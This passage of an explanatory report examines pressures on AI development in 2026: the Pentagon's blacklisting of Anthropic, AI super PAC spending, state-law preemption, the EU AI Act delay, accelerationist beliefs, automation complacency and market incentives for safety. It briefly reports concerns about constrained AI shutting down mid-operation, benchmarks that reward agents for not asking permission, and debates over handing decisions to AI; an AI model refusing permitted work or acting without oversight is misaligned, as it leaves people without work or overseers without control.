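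In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority found it reasonable to worry that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

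Each side had a reasonable argument. Todd Blanche, speaking for the Justice Department, said that control over military operations belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company" (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). Voters can remove a president but have no say over a company's terms of service. Soldiers need to know that a tool will work. But Anthropic was making a technical claim about reliability, and a supplier that thinks its product will fail in a particular use should normally say so. The government could have bought from another supplier without calling Anthropic a security risk.

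The dispute was also more about future uses than present ones. The Congressional Research Service reported that, as of April, the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon. The American military confirmed that it was using advanced AI tools in the war with Iran but said people made the final decisions.

Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but its revenue kept growing quickly. A developer with enough other customers can therefore survive such a designation, but a smaller one that depends on government work might not risk it. The June memorandum extends the threat of losing government business to every supplier. According to a summary distributed by the government contractor Carahsoft, it requires agencies to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" at odds with the administration's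 policy, and it requires the government to ensure that no supplier can disable or alter a system in the field without federal approval.

The Pentagon still had a supplier after Anthropic's refusal. Within hours of Trump's order in February, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for the department's classified networks. Altman said the contract reflected OpenAI's own principles against mass domestic surveillance and for human responsibility over the use of force, including by autonomous weapons. How much those principles limit the Pentagon depends on whether the contract adds anything to existing law and policy. That policy includes the Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons, which it is free to change.

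## How growth, jobs and campaign money affect AI rules at home

Politicians also have domestic reasons for wanting AI companies to keep building. Construction brings growth, wages and tax revenue, and high share prices benefit people with pensions. These gains can arrive before the next election, while the harm from a poorly tested system may come years later, and nobody can say in advance whom it will hurt. When a governor slows a project to make it safer, voters can therefore see the lost gains but not the added safety.

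### What the building boom is worth

American spending on data centres and the equipment inside them has reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, according to the economist Furman (2026) in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*. He used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. But about 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to American output, so the boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3%.

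Rising share prices matter as much as construction, because people who feel richer spend more. Together, construction and the stock market boom had raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. If both ended, growth in Furman's model would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, without a recession. He warns that this is only one model.

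Politicians may hear a much larger figure, such as the one in *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth*, where the investment firm Apollo attributes about 65% of American growth over three quarters to AI investment. Unless that calculation subtracts imports, it counts chips made in Taiwan as American output. The economic stake could also grow. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates in *Financing the AI Buildout* that completing the projected data centres would take investment averaging 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032.

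The figures for jobs are harder to compare. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction employment linked to data centres has risen by 319,000 since 2022, relative to the wider trend in construction (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). The bank also counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. The layoff count leaves out hiring freezes and jobs that were never advertised, so it could miss many of the jobs lost to AI. It may also include cuts that companies blamed on AI but would have made anyway. Federal Reserve economists concluded in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) that the effects on the labour market so far appear small and mixed.

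Whatever the true balance of jobs gained and lost, the construction jobs have a political advantage because they are easier to trace to AI than the losses are. A graduate who can't find work can't tell whether AI is the reason.

Most of those construction jobs end when the building opens. Virginia's legislative auditors reported in 2024 that a typical large data centre needs up to about 1,500 workers at the height of construction but only about 50 to run it. A region that wants to keep its builders employed has to approve another project. Local governments also come to rely on the tax revenue from data centres. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters, says it collects about $26 in tax from data centres for every dollar it spends on services for them. The state, by contrast, gave up $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year by exempting data centres from sales tax.

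### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a great deal at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little to gain. Suppose a safety rule would cost five developers $1 billion each and prevent $10 billion of expected harm, spread evenly over 330 million people. The rule is worth having, but each person gains only about $30 from it, so few would spend an afternoon defending it. A developer could sensibly spend $10 million trying to stop it.

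Companies can lobby officials directly or spend money on elections. OpenAI increased its lobbying spending from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic from $280,000 to $720,000, according to federal disclosures. Election spending has since become much larger. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

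The industry was divided over regulation, which Olson's argument does not account for. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national standard. Federal filings show that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave Public First $1 million, and that the company gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that the money not be spent on elections.

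The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), so the nomination did not go to an opponent of regulation.

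After the primaries, both networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge's analysis of federal records in late October found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. These were some of the exceptions, along with candidates the networks had helped in primaries, from the tallies by Sataua and by White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*:

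| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Groups linked to Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| Montana, 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | Flint conceded |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary | Buckhout conceded |
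| Florida, 25th District | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat); Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary | Marques lost |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: about $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts won |

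Party explains these results better than AI money does. Democrats won six of the seven races, and the seventh was mainly between a Republican and an independent. It was a good year for Democrats, and every Republican in the table who faced a Democrat lost, whichever side the AI money was on.

In South Carolina, though, the money became an issue. Annie Andrews called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

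Super PACs can influence lawmakers without winning many close races. Leading the Future copied the approach of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that attacks a few opponents and gives smaller sums to candidates who are almost certain to win. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), White explains that supporting safe candidates rewards friendly lawmakers and raises the group's success rate, while the attacks frighten other lawmakers. That fear depends on the attacks working, and Fairshake's candidates won only 10 of 18 competitive races, compared with all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites.

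### The attempt to override state laws

Some developers want one national standard instead of different rules in up to 50 states, and some politicians argue that state laws would slow America in its race with China. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for federal protection from state AI laws. Two months later, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most such laws, as part of a tax and spending bill. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected, and Amodei publicly opposed the ban. In July 2025, the Senate removed the ban from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

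Republican leaders tried again that November to override state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but failed to get the measure into the annual defence bill. President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration still has to persuade judges.

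The Justice Department backed xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in its case against Minnesota in August 2026 (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, 2026). The state had banned AI tools that add realistic nudity to pictures of people, with a penalty of $500,000 per violation. xAI argued that the law restricted free speech. In September the judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI appealed. The ruling does not settle whether other state AI laws would survive a similar challenge.

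In June 2026 two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a compromise draft that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and, in return, require twice-yearly audits of the leading developers. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and unions and consumer groups also opposed it (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By September, lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI but had no quick way to agree on a law (McDaniel, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, 2026).

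California's law on frontier developers therefore remains in force. The industry had more success in New York, where companies lobbied to weaken the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fines from $30 million to $3 million. Bargaining over the bill's text seems to have gained the companies more than the later campaign against Bores did.

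### Europe's postponement

In the European Union, companies wanted more time to comply with the AI Act, which sets extra duties for high-risk AI in eight areas, including hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. Developers must manage risks, check their data and design the system so that people can oversee it, override its output and stop it. These duties should prevent a company from installing a high-risk system that nobody can control, although they do not require a person to approve every action.

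Most of these duties were due to begin in August 2026. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission refused at first, then proposed a delay in November, when the technical standards companies needed to comply were still unfinished. The European Parliament adopted the delay in June 2026.

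The EU AI Act's rules for standalone high-risk systems now start in December 2027, 16 months later than planned (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). For AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, they start in August 2028, a year later than planned. The companies thus got a good part of what they asked for, though the duties remain. The requirement to tell people when they are dealing with an AI began in August 2026 as planned. The amendments also eased the burden on smaller organisations and widened the ban on harmful uses to include sexual deepfakes made without consent (ALFIE, *EU AI Act implementation*).

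In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". But even a temporary delay can have a lasting effect by letting more systems qualify for an exemption. The Act largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly.

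### What public opposition has changed

Americans have favoured slower AI development for years. In a July 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which advocates regulation, 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. Gallup found in 2025 that 80% of adults would keep rules on safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. These polls don't show that AI decides anyone's vote, and politicians can ignore opinions that people hold weakly.

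Data centres made the issue more pressing, because people can see them from their homes and may have to pay for the power the centres use. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in the November 2026 elections. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win control of Congress.

Data centres' effect on electricity bills depends on how much spare capacity a region has. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C., pays power plants in advance to be available when demand is high. Its independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion cost of these payments for 2025–26 to existing and expected data centres, and customers eventually pay much of that. But researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that, from 2019 to 2024,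 prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew more, because utilities could spread the fixed cost of the grid over more sales. That pattern may not hold in a region that is already short of power.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. If the states win, developers will have to count more of the harm to users as a cost to themselves, the C in Carlsmith's formula.

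Schools have acted faster because they don't need a new law. In September, Education Week reported that New York City had banned students' use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and that Los Angeles had announced a moratorium for all its students. These decisions affect many children, but developers that sell mainly to businesses lose little revenue from them.

Opposition has so far been better at blocking what the industry wants than at imposing new limits on it. It helped stop the override of state laws, although state officials were also defending their own powers. It has kept data centres out of some towns, but developers can often build elsewhere. Only widespread refusals would make computing power scarce enough to slow the training of new models. Blocking a data centre also does not require companies to keep a person in charge of the AI agents they already use.

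The new Congress could go further when it meets in January 2027. Democrats will control both chambers, but they would need two-thirds of the votes in each to override a Trump veto.

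## Beliefs and habits that favour building and delegating

Beliefs and habits add to the financial and political pressure to build more capable AI and give it more access. Many people who build AI believe that it will save lives or that nobody can stop its development. Many who use it at work have an employer that rewards heavy use, or have seen it succeed so often that they no longer check its output.

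### When delay looks like harm

Founders of leading AI companies have predicted benefits so large that waiting for them can seem cruel. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI predicting that intelligence and energy will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Altman and Greg Brockman called it "imperative" to keep building smarter AI, though they also wanted limits on how far superintelligence surpasses people.

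Anyone who accepts such forecasts can estimate how many people would die because of a delay. About 60 million people die each year, so if advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths. The same arithmetic can also favour waiting. There are 8 billion people alive, so if a year of safety work lowered the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save 8 million lives on average. The promise of cures is therefore a reason to hurry only if waiting would do very little to reduce the danger.

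Some believers also have their own lives at stake. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, observes that future generations would lose little if utopia came slightly later, but people alive today might die just before it arrived. She thinks this tempts people to gamble on building safe AI in time to save themselves.

The hope of faster cures is also a reason to let AI run experiments. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) quotes Amodei's 2024 prediction that AI systems would lead research projects and give humans orders.

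Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that people could get the benefits from powerful AI tools without building AGI. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, supports this. It can't run a laboratory, but it helped its makers win a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. A general system might find drugs that narrow tools would miss. But with either kind of AI, new drugs would still need clinical trials, which take years because researchers have to wait to see how patients fare.

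### "Someone else will build it"

In May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They helped found OpenAI that year. Several of its senior staff left and started Anthropic in 2021, and Musk started xAI in 2023. All these founders could truthfully say that others were already building AI, and each new company gave the rest another rival.

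The belief that AI will inevitably take control is still common. In an October lecture, Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, described a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will take control of companies and governments. Ball said people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026)). *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) recounts a conversation with someone building AI at a large developer, who expected it to rule over humanity. He didn't want this, but said that "we cannot stop at this point".

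Experiments show that believing your own choice doesn't matter can weaken your sense of responsibility. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) offered people €10 to let a healthy mouse be gassed. When each person decided the fate of one mouse, 46.0% took the money. Others decided in groups of eight, without knowing what the rest had chosen. If even one person in a group took the money, all eight mice would die. In these groups 58.6% took it, and every mouse died. The less people thought their own choice mattered, the more likely they were to take the money.

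Acting on the belief also made it truer. If the other seven had behaved like people who decided alone, one person's refusal would have had about a 1.3% chance of saving the mice (0.54⁷). People in groups took the money more often, which lowered that chance to about 0.2% (0.414⁷).

*Morals in multi-unit markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2020) found a larger effect among traders. Each trade cancelled a donation of measles vaccines worth about €1.50. When each trader could make only one trade, 16% tried to trade for a tiny profit. When any trader could supply the whole market, so that someone else could always step in, 83% did. Traders thought such trades were about equally wrong in both markets. Afterwards, they underestimated how much other traders had cared about the donations at the start. AI developers could make the same mistake if they see their rivals racing and conclude that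 those rivals don't care about safety.

A clear social norm may weaken the excuse. An early version of a study by Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir reported that people did not use the excuse when a norm marked the selfish choice as immoral. The 2023 version, *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, says only that the data were consistent with this. No comparable norm forbids building more capable AI.

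These experiments leave out the value of delay. The mice died whether one person or eight took the money, but a developer that stops can slow the whole field even if others continue. In Gan's model, rivals did less research when one developer almost stopped. Grace thinks people who worry about AI tend to treat any economic pressure as irresistible, and so dismiss a delay because it can't last forever.

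The same reasoning can justify giving AI access to weapons. According to Mills, Amodei said in February 2026 that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. This argument is stronger than the excuse in the mouse experiment, because a country without such weapons might lose a war. But it also worsens the security dilemma between rival states.

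### Curiosity, rank and pay

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent the methods behind modern AI, told the *New Yorker* in 2015 that he kept working on it because the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". After leaving Google in 2023, he told the *New York Times* that he consoled himself with the usual excuse that if he hadn't done it, somebody else would have. Grace also sees the appeal, and describes creating minds out of mathematics as a deep intellectual project that people naturally want to join.

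Researchers can take pride in making themselves unnecessary. In July 2025, two OpenAI researchers announced that an agent had helped train a better version of itself. One wrote, with a smiley face, that they were working hard to automate their own job, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?* from If Anyone Builds It. The pay can also be enormous. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

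Benchmarks turn this ambition into public rankings, and the scoring can favour systems that don't stop to ask. Researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". A model with a 25% chance of guessing correctly scores an average of a quarter of a point if it guesses and nothing if it admits doubt. Similarly, when nobody is available to answer questions during a test of agents, a model that waits for permission fails a task it might have finished. Training for high scores on such tests will tend to produce agents that ask less often.

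### Accelerationism

Most developers at least say that AI needs limits. Supporters of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, favour speed on principle. Their manifesto, quoted in The Guardian, says of technological and economic growth that "this engine cannot be stopped", and they claim that the second law of thermodynamics makes AGI inevitable. That law, under which entropy (roughly, disorder) can't fall in an isolated system, would hold whether or not anyone built AGI.

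The investor Marc Andreessen made a moral case against slowing AI in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives," he wrote, and he called preventing AI that would have saved people "a form of murder". He listed "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management" among the ideas he opposed. Someone who agreed would see an approval step as an obstacle to progress.

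Andreessen counts the lives that AI might save but not the deaths it might cause. The creed's influence is also hard to judge. Andreessen later helped fund the super PAC Leading the Future, but his firm invests in AI, so he had a financial reason to do so anyway.

### Employers that reward heavy use

Employers may expect their staff to use AI. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a medical-device company that told about 5,000 employees to send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. Many more people tried the assistant, but a suspicious number stopped right at the target, and 31% of queries were repeated or unrelated to work.

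The company then halved the target. Employees sent about 30 fewer queries for every 100 they had been sending, and about 27 of those 30 had been repeated or off-task. The number of useful queries hardly changed, and monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%. The higher target had evidently wasted people's time, but it had not given the AI more access, because the assistant only answered questions.

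Ranking employees by how much AI they use can encourage them to leave agents unsupervised. A Meta employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that tracked how many tokens, or pieces of text, more than 85,000 colleagues used with AI. The top user used about 281 billion in 30 days, according to Huxiu's *当Token成为绩效，员工被赶进新赛马场* (2026), an average of about 108,000 a second. Much of this was probably text that agents read repeatedly, but nobody could have checked more than a tiny part of the work. An employee who stopped to approve every step could not have ranked high.

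The leaderboard closed two days after it became public. Amazon also shut down an official ranking after staff ran pointless tasks to climb it. The company now tells its engineers that usage is not the goal (Tom's Hardware, *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*), but it has kept its measures of AI use (Tilo, 2026, *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*). The cybersecurity company Mimecast grades employees on how they use AI but gives no credit for saving time (Stoller, 2026, *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them*).

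Employees who doubt the value of AI may still fear falling behind. Huxiu reports that 26 Meta employees sued the company, alleging that it considered their AI use when choosing whom to lay off and kept counting it while they were on medical or parental leave. Whether or not they win, workers who hear of the case have a reason to use AI more and question it less. Lee found that executives at companies that run power plants and factories similarly fear falling behind competitors.

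### Trust after many correct answers

People also check a system less closely once it has worked well for a while. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested this in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Volunteers flew a flight simulator and managed its fuel while an automated system monitored the engines for faults. They caught 82% of the faults the system missed when its reliability kept changing, but only 33% when its reliability stayed constant. People with no other tasks caught almost all of them, so the problem arose when people had to divide their attention.

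Expertise only partly protects people from following an AI's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right assessment about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

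People learn to trust a system mostly from ordinary cases, and may then let it handle unusual ones too. A manager who has seen an agent place 1,000 small orders correctly has learned little about how it would handle a product recall.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 AI leaders argued in public about how far this trust should eventually go. Mills reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent AI. In a February interview that Mills cited, Amodei said society would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. Supporters compare this to driverless cars and say that refusing to hand over control makes no sense once AI is demonstrably safer. Mills also reported that Amodei thinks people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic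 spokesperson said Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", though neither he nor Wang named Anthropic.

Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei replied it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He distinguished letting AI govern from letting it finish a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Axios stood by its report.

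Both accounts can be true, since employees can hold a view that their chief executive rejects. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, finds the denial unconvincing, partly because other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit.

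Amodei's distinction is clear for a car but less clear for a system that decides who gets a hospital bed, because each decision is a task but together they amount to a policy. The companies differ much less on direct access than their statements suggest, because they all sell agents that act for their users. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that no developer has a stable plan for keeping people in control of superintelligence, and that the only alternative he knows of that isn't at least as bad is not to build it.

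### People who resist the pressure

AI researchers disagree about how fast AI should progress. In 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. About 35% thought slower progress would be best for humanity, 27% preferred the speed at the time and 38% wanted faster progress. The median researcher put the chance of AI causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5%. Only about 15% of those invited took part, and the survey predates the progress of 2026, so it can't show what researchers think now. But in July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support efforts to pace AI development.

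Pope Leo XIV has challenged the idea that greater ability entitles a machine to decide. He devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. On October 30 he told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight, and that giving AI legal personhood could obscure human responsibility (Catholic World News, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*). His argument would apply even to an AI that made fewer mistakes than people. He cannot enforce it, but he could help establish the kind of norm that Bartling and Özdemir studied.

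Grace argues that societies often hold back valuable technologies because of concerns about safety or ethics. Her examples include nuclear energy and the genetic modification of humans.

Nuclear energy shows that fear can slow a technology with a large market. Germany closed its last three reactors in 2023, following a decision made after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan. But nuclear power also declined for economic reasons. American utilities were already cancelling reactors before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, because costs had risen and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. Germany could tolerate France and China continuing to use nuclear power because a Chinese reactor does not take customers from a German power company. An AI company, however, can quickly lose customers to a rival with a better model.

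Gene editing of human embryos is a better example of restraint across rival countries. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins. China could have protected his work as a lead over its rivals, but a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. The incentive to edit embryos is weaker than the incentive to build AI, though. Most parents who risk passing on a genetic disease can screen embryos instead, and a country hoping for more capable citizens would have to wait a generation, while AI can earn money within months.

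Both cases count against the claim that people inevitably build whatever is useful, but they don't show that people would hold back when competitors are close and profits come quickly.

### Telling belief from self-interest

People who say AI is too beneficial to stop, or that it can't be stopped, often gain from building it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar criticism of those who promote the idea of a race with China, many of whom stand to benefit through investments or looser rules. Such a motive is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't make a belief insincere or false.

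Statements people made before they had money at stake are useful evidence of their beliefs. Altman's 2015 email predates OpenAI's revenue, so he did not invent its argument to defend the company's profits, though he already wanted to beat Google. People also show what they believe when they give something up. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he thought this would cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. Such cases are rare, and they mostly show that people who want more caution are sincere.

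Falk and colleagues used a method that could test the belief in inevitability more directly. In a second experiment, about donations to a children's cancer charity, they asked people who had no decision to make to predict what the participants would do. Their predictions were very similar to the participants' own, which suggests that the participants had not simply invented a convenient excuse. Researchers could likewise ask AI company employees and informed outsiders how much rivals would slow down if one developer paused, and pay them for accurate answers. Employees may know more about their rivals, so both groups would need to see the same evidence. If the employees still expected less restraint than the outsiders did, and turned out to be wrong, self-interest would be a likely explanation.

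## What competition does to safety spending, testing and safeguards

Safety work takes resources that developers could use to improve the next model or release it sooner. Some of it pays for itself, because customers want a model that does what they ask and rarely makes things up. Other safety work mainly protects people who will never buy the product, and this is the work that a developer under pressure from rivals has the least reason to fund.

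### Safety that sells and safety that costs

Work that makes a model more reliable, better at following instructions or harder to misuse also makes it a better product. A bank won't let an agent handle payments if a stranger can talk it into sending money. Customers see much less benefit when a developer tests a model for two more months, leaves out a profitable feature or reserves computing power for safety research. A system's safety tax is the capability, speed or revenue that its developer gives up to make it safer.

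Filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons are a good example, because they protect the public much more than the person using the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper by Anthropic researchers, found that such filters increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7% and led it to refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. In January 2026 Anthropic said a later design added only about 1% to the computing power needed. Anthropic spent roughly $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026. On a bill of that size, the later design would cut the added cost from about $570 million to $24 million. A developer can afford a small added cost even in a very competitive market, so research that makes safeguards cheaper may do as much good as a promise to use them.

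When safety makes a model much more expensive or less capable, buyers are unlikely to choose it, partly because they can't observe rare failures. Suppose a risky model fails seriously once in 100,000 uses and a safer one fails once in a million. A business that uses a model 12,000 times a year has an 89% chance of seeing no serious failure that year from the risky model and a 99% chance of seeing none from the safer one. After a year, most customers of either model would report no serious failures.

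Buyers also have little reason to pay for other people's protection. Suppose each failure costs the business $1,000 and everyone else $100,000. The safer model prevents nine failures in every million uses, which is worth about 1 cent per use to the business and 90 cents per use to other people. If the safety work adds 5 cents to the price of each use, a business that knows these figures will still choose the riskier model. Honest test results would help buyers compare models, but most of the cost of failures would still fall on other people.

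### A model of who pays for safer AI

Many people use AI through a company that has built its own product on a developer's model. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyses how much each side would spend on safety. In Tsoy's example, competing travel agencies use the same model in their booking chatbots, and a chatbot may give a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation. The developer and the agencies make their decisions in four stages:

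1. The developer decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each agency bargains with the developer over the fee for using it.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add for its own chatbot.
4. The agencies decide how much to sell and compete for customers.

Accidents cost the agencies money through lost reputation or fines. The developer suffers no direct loss, but it can charge more for a safer model. An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

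a + b / N^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the extra cost of accidents with very little safety training, and β measures how quickly training reduces accidents. N is the total amount of useful training data. The agency's data count in full because they come from its own business, while the developer's more general data count for less.

Each agency adds training data until the next example would cost more than it saves. If the developer does more training, the agencies do that much less, so total training rises only when the developer exceeds the level the agencies would have reached anyway.

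Tsoy's main result is that competing agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. It counts those sales as a gain, although the industry gains nothing when a customer moves between agencies.

More competition does not necessarily make each product safer, because with more agencies in the market, each sells less and therefore saves less by preventing accidents. The following figures come from putting invented values into Tsoy's formulas (β = 1, with products halfway between unrelated and identical) and apply when the agencies still do some of the training themselves.

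| Number of agencies | Safety training behind each product, compared with two agencies | Compared with the level that maximises industry profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 115% |
| 5 | 83% | 153% |
| 10 | 67% | 200% |

As the market grows from two agencies to ten, the training behind each product falls by a third. But it exceeds the industry's preferred level by a growing margin, because that level falls even faster. Making the products more alike also reduces training at first, and increases it only when they are already close substitutes.

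Competition between agencies can raise the total amount of safety training when the developer does most of it. The developer's training makes every agency's chatbot safer, so the developer can earn a return from each agency. With enough agencies, the developer does all the safety training, and each additional agency gives it a reason to do more.

The developer may still do too little safety training, because it has to share the benefit with the agencies. Suppose it pays for the training but bargaining gives it only half of what the agencies gain, and its general data are only moderately useful to them. With a flat fee, Tsoy's formulas then imply that it will collect a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. The agencies would all be better off if they paid for more, but each negotiates its own fee. If the developer charges by the amount of text instead, it does even less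 safety training, because this discourages agencies from using the model.

Tsoy's analysis fits everyday errors, such as rude replies and bad advice. It leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that safety training never makes the model less useful, so it covers only the kind of safety that customers want. The travel agencies in the analysis compete with each other, but the only AI developer has no rivals. Race models that include rival developers mostly predict less safety.

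### Promises that depend on rivals

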